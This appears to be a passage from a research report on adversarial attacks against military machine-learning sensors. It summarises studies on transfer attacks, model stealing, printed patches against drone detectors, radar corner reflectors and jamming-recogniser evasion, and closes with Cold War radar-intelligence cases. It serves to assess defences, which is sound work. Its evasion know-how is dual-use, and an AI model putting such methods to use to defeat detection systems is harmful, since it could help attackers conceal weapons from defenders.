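The result applies only partly to military sensors. It requires people whom the defender wants to let through and who will adjust their behavior to pass, such as the crews of airliners and merchant ships near a guarded coast. They will gladly follow a published route or answer a radio call to avoid looking like an attack, which makes the real attacker easier to pick out. A missile launcher in a forest has no innocent counterpart that tries to look less like a launcher, so the argument for openness mostly does not apply to a model that searches forests.

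The defender can also disclose true but partial information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who don't know the rule but share beliefs about which rules are likely, and who choose the response that works out best on average. Partial disclosure can raise accuracy, because the right amount of information helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to pass too.

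The model's description of the attacker is useful in itself because it covers someone who acts on a guess. Suppose the planner from the earlier example, who knew only that the alert comes somewhere between 25 and 60 flights, considers every value equally likely. Each flight beyond 24 then adds one thirty-sixth to the chance of an alert. If the harm to him from an alert is less than the value of 36 flights, he should ignore the threshold and fly. If the harm is greater, he should stop at 24, and learning the exact threshold would let him fly 17.5 more flights a day on average.

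## Laboratory experiments that vary how much the attacker knows

Theory can show how many probes an attacker needs, but not how much less effective the attack becomes if some probes go unanswered. To measure that, researchers keep the target fixed, remove one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time, and count how many attacks still work.

### Five levels of knowledge against one small classifier

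For RAND's 2022 report, Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple neural network that sorts pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour photographs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten equally common classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers used an early attack called the fast gradient sign method, which makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, in whichever direction it calculates will increase the model's error.

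An attacker with full knowledge runs the calculation on the target model itself, while any other attacker runs it on a surrogate (a stand-in model) and hopes the result also works on the target. Whenever the attacker didn't know the target's architecture (the size and arrangement of the network), the researchers gave his surrogate a different one.

| What the attacker has | Target's accuracy under attack | Fall from 73%, in points |
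|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |
| Neither, and only blurred pictures to train on | 20% | 53 |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. An attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture still did about 85% as much damage as one who had the trained model. Not knowing the data weakened the attack by 5 points and not knowing the architecture by 6, a difference too small to show which matters more.

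The gap between 8% and 18% grows with repeated observations. Suppose each satellite pass recognises a disguised launcher with one of those probabilities, independently of the others. After ten passes, the launcher has a 43% chance of remaining hidden if its owner had the trained model, and 14% if he had neither the data nor the architecture. Real passes over the same object are not independent, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

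The figures give little support to RAND's advice to protect the parameters and the training data first, since hiding the parameters alone lowered the attacker's results by only 2 points. Secrecy mainly makes more work for the attacker, who without the data must collect and label thousands of pictures for his surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues suggest in a note that the defender weigh the burden of keeping such details secret against the minor advantage they give an attacker.

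### Why RAND still calls the attacks hard

These results seem to conflict with the same report's finding that attacks are difficult partly because they require so much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of building a surrogate and the difficulty of delivering an attack in the field.

They suspect that a surrogate was unusually easy to build here, because CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's model closely resembled the target. The blurring in the table's last row imitates a mild difference between the two sides' cameras, such as in resolution, but a real attacker might have no comparable pictures at all. Public radar images are especially scarce. RAND used a set called MSTAR, which shows ten types of vehicle, each cropped and centred. Hardly any public radar images show vehicles in a wider landscape.

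The laboratory attacker edited every pixel of a stored picture, but an attacker outdoors has to change the object itself. In RAND's trial with a Jeep, this was hard even with full knowledge of the detector, so stealing the model's weights would not remove the difficulty. That is a good reason to doubt that the attacks work in the field, but it doesn't show that they need much knowledge of the model.

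RAND's sound tests fit the phrase "high knowledge requirements" better. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds nearly inaudible noise to a recording and requires full knowledge of the model for which the noise is calculated. Zhang and colleagues calculated the noise for a model that transcribes speech, then played the result to another model that identifies speakers. Correct identifications fell from 82% to 70%. Two methods that require no knowledge of either model did more harm. Ordinary static reduced correct identifications to 56%, and a lower sampling rate reduced them to 32%. Only turning down the volume did less harm than the Carlini-Wagner attack, leaving 75%. The Carlini-Wagner attack might have done better against the transcription model, for which the noise was calculated.

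Attackers also needed less and less knowledge of their targets. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition that needs only the target's answers to queries. In 34% to 68% of transfer tests, its recordings also fooled models it had not queried.

### When the attacker doesn't know what the detector measures

The attacker in RAND's experiments always knew the feature set, because the target and every surrogate model took raw pixels as input. A state facing a warning system that counts flights, ships and radar signals doesn't have that advantage. Malware detectors are a closer comparison, because their designers choose which features to measure and often keep some of them secret.

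Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested five attackers against Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin checks whether an app contains certain items, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a particular web address. Like the invented model that counts flights and ships, it adds up weighted indicators. The five attackers, in order of knowledge, were one who

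- changes nothing;
- runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial program that scrambles code, without knowing anything about Drebin;
- knows the feature set, has a collection of apps of his own, and makes the malware resemble the harmless ones;
- also knows the learning algorithm and trains a surrogate;
- has the trained model.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps. Scrambling the malware hardly helped it evade detection, and the detection rate never fell below 90%. The attacker with the trained model could reduce detection to 60% by changing only two items per app. Imitating harmless apps worked less well for the same number of changes, but with enough changes the malware became almost identical to harmless apps in everything Drebin measured. At that point no learning algorithm could have reliably separated the two, and the attacker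 no longer needed to know the weights.

Scrambling failed mainly because it changed things that Drebin doesn't use. For example, it gave the app's own functions random names but left alone most of the system calls and permissions from which Drebin takes its features. The most effective form of scrambling hid many of the system calls. An air force might make the same mistake by disguising its aircraft when the rival's model only counts take-offs.

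However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the feature set. DexGuard's makers designed it to stop people copying legitimate software, so the second attacker wasn't really trying to evade a detector. The three better-informed attackers all knew the whole feature set, so the comparison doesn't test partial knowledge of it.

The experiment does show that knowing the weights helps an attacker when a few of them dominate the score. Demontis and colleagues built a version of Drebin that limits how much weight any one item can have. The attacker with the trained model then had to change fifteen items instead of two to bring detection down to 60%. If every item had the same weight, he would do just as well by choosing items at random, so stealing the weights would gain him nothing.

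### Taking away one kind of knowledge at a time

In 2014 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, in four scenarios that differed in what the attacker knew. They divided this knowledge into features, training set and classifier. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues considered that division too coarse in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) and added a fourth item. Their FAIL framework varies features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage (the share of the features that the attacker can change).

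They applied it to three attacks. One was an evasion attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. The other two were poisoning attacks, in which the attacker slips correctly labelled examples into the training data so that the retrained model misjudges one chosen item. The poisoning targets were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a copy of Drebin. The success rates were:

| What the attacker lacks | Evading the digit reader | Poisoning the image classifier | Poisoning Drebin |
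|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact architecture or algorithm | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| The ability to change some of the features | 4–80% | 70–78% | 32% |

Not knowing some of the features hindered the attacker most against the digit reader and Drebin. An attacker who knew 60% of Drebin's features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding features is the most promising form of secrecy for a defender.

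The digit result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. To hide features, the researchers removed a border three or six pixels wide from the pictures used to train the attacker's surrogate. The outermost pixels in this dataset are almost always blank, so removing the narrower border hid very little about the digits, yet no more than 7% of the attacks succeeded. Even when the attacker had 70% of the target's own training pictures and every feature, only 18% succeeded. This attack seems to fail whenever the surrogate differs from the target at all, so its results are poor evidence of which difference matters most.

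The Drebin result is more convincing because its success rates vary widely with the kind of knowledge the attacker lacks. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when their CIFAR-10 target scrambled the order of its pixels in a way the attacker couldn't copy. Attacks became much less effective however much the attacker knew about the rest of the model, although scrambling also reduced the target's accuracy by 20%. In the image-poisoning column, by contrast, no gap in the attacker's knowledge made much difference, perhaps because the remaining pixels of a photograph still contain most of what a classifier needs. If so, keeping features secret protects a system that adds up a few dozen distinct indicators more than it protects one that classifies images.

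An ignorant attacker also did far worse in Suciu's evasion experiments than in RAND's, likely in part because the two attackers had different aims. RAND counted any wrong label as a success, which is enough for someone hiding a launcher. Suciu's attacker had to make the digit reader produce one particular wrong label, as a decoy must. When a model distinguishes many classes, decoy builders may therefore depend more on inside knowledge than people who want to hide.

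### Success on the surrogate

Suciu and colleagues also recorded how often each attack worked on the attacker's own surrogate, the only result he can see without a feedback channel. When they hid part of the image, up to 86% of the attacks on the digit reader worked on the surrogate, but at most 7% worked on the target. When the attacker's network had one layer too few, 99% worked on the surrogate and 10% on the target. The attacker with a fifth of Drebin's features expected 79% of his poisoning attempts to succeed, but only 3% did.

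Rehearsing on a surrogate model can mislead an attacker most when he knows little about the real one. If he builds the surrogate without the ship count, for example, no amount of testing on it will show him that ships matter. He could compare several surrogates built on different guesses to see where they disagree. But if they all leave out the same indicator, they will agree with each other even though they are wrong.

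### Newer tests of transfer

These experiments, run between 2014 and 2022, are now dated. Most used small models, and researchers have since designed attacks specifically to transfer between models. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested one of these attacks on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker never queried the target and could change each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness steps.

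They compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, whose training includes attacked pictures to make them resistant to such pictures. The surrogates were small models and the targets larger ones, from several families of network. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked pictures, so a lower figure means a better attack.

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
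|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so comparing the figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row. The adversarially trained surrogate did better in both columns. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find out how his rival trained its model, because he can use the same surrogate in either case. If he used an ordinary surrogate against an adversarially trained target, the target would classify nearly half the pictures correctly.

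The pattern also held between convolutional networks, the older standard design for image models, and the newer vision transformers. A well-chosen surrogate can thus make up for some ignorance about the target's architecture and training method, but not about the task or the data, because surrogates and targets had all learned to sort the same public photographs. In RAND's terms, this attacker had the training data but not the architecture.

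### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who can query the target model can train a surrogate model on its answers. Researchers call this model stealing. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and examined the 47 that deal with image classifiers (*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, 2025).

The attackers in those papers start with very different data and access. Some have pictures from the same source as the target's training data. Others have pictures of the same kind of subject from a different source, unrelated pictures, or only artificial ones. Some see only the target's label for each picture, while others see a probability for every class or even a map of the regions that influenced the answer. The review's highest category of query budget starts at a million queries.

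Researchers judge the copy in three ways. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Transferability is the share of attacks that fool the copy and then also fool the target. Only transferability matters directly to someone planning an evasion, and a copy can have high fidelity but low transferability.

A copy can agree with a model on almost every input and still be useless for planning an attack. With its threshold at 0.80, the imaginary radar model from the first section raised 107 alerts a day on 100,000 image tiles, and seven of those alerts were for real launchers. A copy that never raises an alert would agree with it on 99,893 tiles, a fidelity of 99.9%. To build a useful copy, the attacker therefore still needs some probes that the model flags.

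Oliynyk and colleagues could not determine how much each advantage helps the thief, because only a small fraction of the attacks they reviewed are comparable with one another. The experiments differed in the data, outputs and query budgets available to the thief. A quarter of the possible combinations appear in only one or two papers, and some appear in none. Most papers did not clearly state what the thief was supposed to know, so the reviewers had to infer it from the experiments.

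These experiments did not include attacks that can reveal a model's architecture or weights by measuring a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Some of those attacks require access to the hardware, which a state might get by capturing a drone that runs its model on board.

### Attacks with unrelated data

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the number of queries by using data and a model that have little to do with the target. It starts from the observation that there are far fewer useful ways to alter a picture than pixels in it.

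Suppose that a model scores a picture for each class and gives the right class a lead of m over its nearest rival. Let w be a list with one number per pixel value, showing how fast the rival gains on the right class as that value rises. If the scores change in a straight line, the smallest alteration that removes the lead is

δ = (m ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The attacker should therefore change each pixel value in proportion to its effect. The list w is a combination of the model's sensitivities for individual classes, so there can be no more independent directions than classes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A model that only separates launchers from everything else has at most two.

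The proof applies to one model near one picture. It shows that few directions are useful, but doesn't give an outsider a way to find them. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that different models share many of these directions. Their attacker takes a reference model whose architecture and training data differ from the target's, and a set of auxiliary pictures whose subjects and labels don't match the target's. He finds the directions that affect the reference model most and tries only combinations of those on the target.

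The researchers report that this made several existing attacks more effective and reduced the number of queries, even when the reference model and the pictures differed substantially from the target's. This is some of the best evidence that an attacker needs neither the training data nor the architecture. But he still needs the target's scores, or at least its labels, which a rival's satellite doesn't give him. He must also be able to alter the input as precisely as the method requires.

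### Public pictures and private sensors

Experiments on public image sets consistently show that models with different architectures share weaknesses when they have learned the same task from similar data. How far this applies to a classified sensor depends on where its model came from. Builders often start with a public model already trained on millions of ordinary photographs, then train it further on their own images. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that earlier work on model stealing overlooked this practice. An attacker who starts from the same public model may get much of the resemblance between surrogate and target without extra effort, so it would help him to find out which model the rival used.

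An attacker gets no such help against a radar model trained from scratch on secret images. The experiments with "unknown" data are of limited use here, because in nearly all of them the attacker's pictures resemble the target's or at least share their format, with both sides using ordinary colour photographs of the same size. Nobody in these studies had to build a surrogate for a sensor whose output they had never seen, without knowing its wavelength, resolution or software corrections.

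The public sets also contain equal numbers of pictures in each class, and models trained on them choose the class with the highest score, so they have no alert threshold. The Drebin test has one, but none of its attackers knows everything except the threshold. The experiments therefore do not measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the threshold.

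## Physical trials against aerial cameras and radar

Zhang and colleagues wanted to see how much it matters that an attacker can't choose a sensor's height or viewing angle. They gave their attacker complete knowledge of three detectors and then tried the attack outdoors.

### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

A professional photographer used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open desert. In some runs the Jeep carried adversarial patches, which are sheets printed with coloured patterns calculated to confuse a particular detector. Other patches lay on the ground along its route.

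Each detector was trained on a different set of overhead images, one of which was RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. None of the three had a category for Jeeps, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building, but all three located it in most frames without patches.

When the researchers digitally pasted the patches into stored pictures, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. Outdoors, patches filmed from a height of 100 feet caused two of the detectors to register the Jeep as two objects. The patches stopped working above roughly that height.

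Printing doesn't explain the whole gap. The stored pictures came from the same collections the detectors were trained on, and two of those collections showed towns and suburbs, not desert. Zhang and colleagues also give no detection rates for the outdoor footage, so it is unclear how often the patches worked below 100 feet. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) also found such attacks much harder outdoors than earlier work had suggested. But Hartnett co-wrote the RAND report, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

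### How much of a pattern reaches the camera

The patches failed with height because each pixel of a picture records the average colour of a piece of ground. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the loss of detail as

ρ = R × g ÷ s

where R is the number of small squares across the printed pattern, s is the pattern's width, g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and ρ is the number of squares that share a pixel. In their example, a panel 2 metres wide has 256 squares across it and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so about seven squares blur into one. The camera can therefore make out only about 36 separate points across the panel. At twice the distance it makes out 18, and a camera whose pixels each cover 30 centimetres makes out fewer than seven.

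The attacker can compensate with a larger, coarser pattern. Zhang and colleagues compare their trial with a more realistic case, an aircraft watching from 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away. Even directly below that aircraft, a patch that only just works at 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to look the same to the same camera. A reconnaissance camera has a much longer lens, which reduces that factor, but they still expect the attacker to need patches at least the size of football fields. Nobody tested this estimate, but if it is roughly right, patches could protect only things that stay in one place.

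The low viewing angle adds to the difficulty. At 250 kilometres, the aircraft is less than two degrees above the horizon, so a 2-metre panel lying flat on a roof looks about 6 centimetres deep.

A defender can exploit this sensitivity to scale by resizing each image before running the detector, or by running several detectors, each designed for vehicles of a different apparent size. Zhang and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that one patch would fool all of them. Video also makes the attack harder, because even a patch that nearly always works will fail in an occasional frame.

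### Patches that worked from higher up

The 100-foot limit applies to RAND's patches and camera and isn't a general rule. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports results for three cars filmed from about 40 metres (130 feet) up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet). The roof patches measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres, and the attacker again had complete knowledge of the detector.

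The researchers divided the detector's average score with the patch by its average score without it. From 40 metres, the roof patches left between 20% and 34% of the score. Patterned strips laid around the car left 43% in one test and 75% in another, although they had outperformed the roof patches in computer tests. From 60 metres, one roof patch left 21% in the shade, while others left 51% and 75% in direct sun. An attacker who relied on the computer tests would have chosen the wrong design, and one who didn't know the time of the overflight couldn't have predicted how well either design would work. The paper credits its table of outdoor results to an earlier study, so the results may not be new evidence.

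A lower score also doesn't guarantee that the detector will miss the car. If a patch cuts a car's usual score of 0.95 to a quarter, the car still scores about 0.24 and will be detected if the threshold is lower than that.

Part of the effect does not depend on the pattern. In the same paper's computer tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29%. Shrestha and colleagues therefore compared every patch with a control of the same size, and concluded that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. Even in simulation, the calculated pattern reduced the performance of the four detectors they tested by at most 2.6 percentage points more than the control did.

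Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decals and found no sign that the attack carried over to real photographs. But the trial could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the trial could not show whether printing had weakened the attack.

### Reflectors in front of a radar

An attacker can change a radar image cheaply with corner reflectors, which are sets of three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source. A reflector a foot wide appears as a spot bright enough to obscure nearby objects, and several reflectors facing different ways cover most directions.

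Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in simulation. They trained a detector to find and identify vehicles in MSTAR pictures that had already been stitched into larger landscapes. They then calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the pictures.

They measured the detector's performance by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0% to 100%. The detector draws boxes and ranks them by confidence, and a box counts as correct if it fits a vehicle closely and has the right type label. Suppose a scene contains two tanks, and the first and third boxes correctly mark them. By the time the detector has found the first tank, 100% of its boxes are correct, and by the second, 67% are. The average is 83%, and mAP is the mean of such averages over all the vehicle types.

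The detector scored 57% without reflectors, 32% with reflectors centred on the vehicles, and 57% with reflectors scattered at random over the scene. After the researchers retrained it on pictures with centred reflectors, it scored 56% on such pictures. They also searched for the best positions for three reflectors, which they could do on only a few pictures, and found that all three belonged close to a single vehicle.

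This attack requires hardly any knowledge of the model, since anyone who knows that a radar is in use can put a reflector on top of a vehicle. But mAP also falls when the detector finds a tank and misclassifies it as a lorry, which may not help the tank's crew. And because mAP summarizes performance across the whole ranking of detections, it doesn't give the detection rate at any one threshold.

Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide something. Simple image-processing software can find bright spots without machine learning, and a suspicious defender may send a camera to look. They didn't test larger reflectors, which they expect could cover a scene completely.

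### Hiding from a radar at an unknown angle

A reflector's brightness depends on where the radar is. According to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker knew the angle and could point every reflector at the radar. *SAIPAS* drops that assumption, but its attacker still knows the recognition model completely, as well as the radar's technical specifications, including its frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and imaging method.

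One reflector gives a strong echo over a quarter of the compass, so four reflectors facing 90 degrees apart cover every direction. The remaining choices are each reflector's position and tilt and the direction in which the whole set points. With four reflectors that makes 13 numbers, written together as Θ. A search program looks for the values that

maximise (1 ÷ N) × [loss₁(Θ) + loss₂(Θ) + … + loss_N(Θ)]

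where N is the number of viewing angles in the sample and each loss measures how badly the model does on the picture from one angle, after the program has added the reflectors' calculated echoes. The program breeds new arrangements from the best earlier ones. It works with views about 10 degrees apart, and the researchers then test the winner on the views in between.

They measured success by the fooling rate, the share of correctly recognised pictures that the model gets wrong once the reflectors are there.

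| What the attacker knows and uses | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Angle unknown, four reflectors in random positions | 7.4% |
| Angle unknown, three reflectors in calculated positions | 40.7% |
| Angle unknown, four in calculated positions | 69.1% |
| Angle unknown, eight in calculated positions | 82.2% |
| Angle known to within 45 degrees, one reflector | 47.3% |
| Angle known exactly, one reflector | 99.2% |

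An attacker can apparently make up for not knowing the angle by using more reflectors. The last figure overstates how well an attacker with exact knowledge would do, because Lemeire and colleagues scored the attack on the same picture they had calculated it for. The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% shows that the reflectors' positions matter a great deal, and the attacker needs either the model or a good surrogate to calculate them.

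The attack also worked on some models other than the one used to design it. Reflector positions worked out on a small radar-recognition network called AConvNet fooled a different network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Positions worked out on other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 resisted attacks designed on any of the others. All five networks had trained on the same public pictures of the same ten vehicles, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work if the attacker knew neither the target's architecture nor its training data.

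The models in these tests can only classify a target as one of ten vehicle types, with no option for "no vehicle", so every success means that the model misclassified one military vehicle as another. That may be enough to disguise a valuable vehicle as a common one, but it doesn't conceal that a vehicle is there.

Lemeire and colleagues didn't build anything, and they know of no one who has completed an attack on radar recognition in flight. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and parts of the vehicle that would block a reflector from view. It also assumes the reflectors are placed exactly, and at some of the calculated positions they might obstruct a hatch or a gunsight. If the vehicle moves, the crew may have to mount and align the reflectors again.

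### Fooling a radar's jamming recogniser

In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows less about the target model. He doesn't know its architecture or weights, but he knows its input format and can send and receive the same kinds of signal as the radar. He designs the attack on a surrogate model, without probing the target.

The target is a network that identifies the type of jamming a radar is receiving. For example, a jammer may record the radar's pulse and send back several delayed copies that look like extra aircraft. A radar that recognises the technique can respond to it. The attacker therefore adds a small disturbance, at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, meant to make the network misidentify the technique while the false aircraft stay convincing.

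To find a disturbance that works on unknown networks, the attacker cuts the signal into three pieces at random points. He shifts each piece slightly in time, then either adds noise to it or rotates its phase (its position in the wave's cycle). He calculates the small change that would most mislead his surrogate, averages it over ten distorted versions of the signal, and repeats this 20 times. Distorting the pieces separately keeps the attack from relying on patterns across the whole signal that only the surrogate uses.

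Xing and colleagues tested this on all 72 pairings of nine networks. On average, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against a network it wasn't designed on, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. When the signal wasn't cut into pieces, the success rate fell to 47%. Success still depended on the networks' architecture. Attacks designed on convolutional networks succeeded 77% of the time against recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step, but 53% of the time against transformers.

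Xing and colleagues' attack kept a 100% success rate in tests with shifted timing and rotated phase, but those tests used only examples that already worked, on the same network used to design them. Because real jamming data is classified, they simulated all the signals, and the surrogates and targets used the same simulated dataset. The attack also had little effect on a few types of jamming. The study is evidence that an attacker with the right kind of signals can succeed without the weights and architecture, but it concerns a radar's response to jamming and doesn't show that an aircraft could go undetected.

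The most realistic trial gave the attacker the most knowledge, and the trials that took some away were all simulated:

| Trial | The attacker knows | Simulated | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Jeep | The whole detector | The first test, on stored pictures | Printed patches, filmed from a drone |
| Zhang and colleagues, reflectors | That a radar is looking, and where his own vehicle is | The reflectors' echoes | Nothing |
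| Lemeire and colleagues | The radar's specifications and the model (or a surrogate), but not the angle | The reflectors' echoes | Nothing |
| Xing and colleagues | The input format and kinds of signal, but not the model | The jamming, the distortions and the receiver | Nothing |

### Recordings sent by radio

In signals intelligence, too, an attack worked on stored files but failed over a real channel. Zhang and colleagues recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and used the Carlini-Wagner attack to alter it so that a transcription program wrote "continue forward", although a listener heard no difference. When they played such recordings into a microphone and sent them by radio, the attack stopped working. However, unaltered recordings also arrived with too much static for the program to transcribe, so the trial can't show whether the attack failed because it was fragile or because the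 radio link was poor.

Lowering a recording's sampling rate by only 10%, one of the cruder distortions, made speaker identification much less accurate, though a listener wouldn't notice the change. A defender can train models on many sampling rates, convert every recording to the lowest one, or look for the tampering itself. When the researchers plotted the recordings by their main statistical differences, the crudely altered ones separated clearly from normal speech, but the Carlini-Wagner recordings did not.

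### Several sensors at once

RAND argues for combining sensors because a pattern that fools a camera doesn't affect a radar. Zhang and colleagues didn't build or attack a system that combines sensors. Attacks on different sensors can even work against each other, because a reflector that confuses the radar's software may bring a camera overhead.

The Uber crash described in the first section suggests caution about simple majority voting among sensors. The car carried a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. The camera didn't detect the pedestrian until two seconds before the impact. Two of the three sensors failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. An attacker may therefore not need to defeat each sensor separately if an unusual object confuses several of them for the same reason.

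Zhang and colleagues recommend that a fusion system keep a running record of every object and match each new detection to that record, even when the label changes. An attack that only makes the label alternate between "lorry" and "building" would achieve little against such a system.

### What reconnaissance would have to cover besides the model

The first section listed viewing geometry, the fusion rule and the update schedule among the things an attacker would need to know. These trials add some details that a copy of the trained model wouldn't give him either:

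- how much ground one pixel covers, which decides how large and coarse a pattern must be;
- the time of each pass, and with it the light;
- a radar's frequency, bandwidth and polarisation;
- what the software does to the data before the model receives it, such as rescaling pictures or resampling sound.

Some of this information is easier to learn than a model's weights. Anyone with a suitable receiver in a radar's beam can pick up its signal, and satellites follow predictable orbits. But knowing the exact details of one pass becomes less useful as the number of passes grows. Lemeire and colleagues count 48 radar satellites operated by a single company, ICEYE, in June 2025. The software that prepares the data, however, runs on the defender's own computers and may be as hard to reach as the model.

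## Intelligence cases: radar thresholds and warning indicators learned from rivals

Intelligence services were working out the settings of rivals' sensors long before any of those sensors used machine learning. Around 1960 the CIA was building the Oxcart, a spy plane that would fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound. Its designers used sharp edges, tilted rudders and radar-absorbing materials to shrink its echo, hoping that Soviet radars would miss it. The CIA didn't know how small the echo had to be, because it didn't know how powerful or sensitive the radars were, or how many the Soviets had. In *Engineering in the CIA*, Poteat describes how he and other CIA engineers tried to find out.

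### Measuring a radar's power from outside

A listening post could record a radar's frequency, pulse rate and pulse width, but these gave only a rough idea of its performance. Photographs could mislead badly, and estimates based largely on them put Bar Lock, a new Soviet early-warning radar, at up to 5 megawatts for each of its five transmitters. In 1958 the CIA flew a cargo plane with measuring equipment along the air corridors to Berlin to pick up the signal directly. Nance (1968), in *Quality ELINT*, reports that the equipment was crude but indicated somewhat less than 1 megawatt per transmitter, a figure other sources later confirmed.

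An error of that size would mislead anyone designing an aircraft to avoid the radar. The strength of an echo is proportional to

P × σ ÷ R⁴

where P is the radar's power, R is the distance to the aircraft, and σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it looks to radar. The fourth power appears because the pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back. If designers believe that P is 5 megawatts when it is really 1, they will expect the radar to detect their aircraft about 50% farther away than it can. To stay hidden at a given distance, they will try to make σ five times smaller than necessary.

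From 1963 the CIA ran a larger measurement programme, and tested the prototype equipment on an American radar first. The crew had to know the aircraft's exact position and how well its antenna received signals from every angle. At low frequencies the aircraft's body distorted reception so much that they towed the antenna behind the aircraft. Ideally they would fly from the horizon to directly over the radar, but they rarely could, and some measurements stopped 15 degrees above the horizon. The low angles mattered most, however, because radars first detect aircraft there. Some projects took fewer than six flights and others more than 40.

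The Soviets could do little to prevent this, because a radar has to transmit to work. Poteat and his colleagues could detect radars even from New Jersey, where they pointed a 60-foot antenna at the moon and picked up reflected signals from Tall King, a powerful early-warning radar. As the earth and moon turned, one radar site after another came into view, and the engineers plotted their positions.

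The measurements also let the Americans check their surrogates. US Air Force units had simulated Soviet radars, and according to Nance they several times arranged to use the CIA's equipment to compare the simulators' antenna patterns with those of real radars in the Soviet Union. An attacker who trains a surrogate model on public pictures usually can't compare it with the real system in this way.

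### Ghost aircraft over Cuba

A radar's range also depends on the weakest echo its receiver can detect and on whether the operator notices it. Poteat and his team started Project PALLADIUM to measure the two together by making false aircraft appear on Soviet radar screens.

The equipment received the radar's pulse, delayed it slightly and sent it back. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes, so each extra microsecond of delay made the ghost aircraft appear 150 metres farther away, and changing the delay smoothly made it seem to fly. The strength of the returned pulse set the ghost's apparent size, and the team needed the power measurements to set it correctly. If the team had assumed 5 megawatts for a radar that had only 1, a ghost meant to have a cross-section of one square metre would have appeared to have a cross-section of five square metres. They would then have concluded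 that the radar could detect much smaller aircraft than it really could.

The hard part was finding out which ghosts the Soviets had seen. The team discovered that it could monitor certain Soviet communication links and hear in real time whether the radar crews were tracking a ghost, so every operation included eavesdroppers from the National Security Agency (NSA).

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the team used the method to test the radar of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. It put the equipment on a destroyer, with only the antenna above the horizon of the radars near Havana, and simulated an American fighter about to fly over Cuba. The team expected the early-warning radar to track the simulated aircraft and the missile crews to switch on their own radar. A submarine in Havana Bay would then surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the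 simulated aircraft's path. The smallest sphere that the missile crews reported would show how small an aircraft they could track.

A sphere has the same radar cross-section from every side. If it is large compared with the radar's wavelength, that cross-section equals the area of a circle with the same diameter. A sphere about 1.1 metres across has a cross-section of one square metre, whatever the radar's power, so the spheres avoided the main source of error in the ghosts.

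Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost aircraft, and the team kept it just ahead of them. When a pilot radioed that he could see it and was about to fire, an engineer switched the ghost off. In a later memoir, *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, Poteat (2014) adds that Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian freighter the day before, so the team thought the destroyer itself might come under attack.

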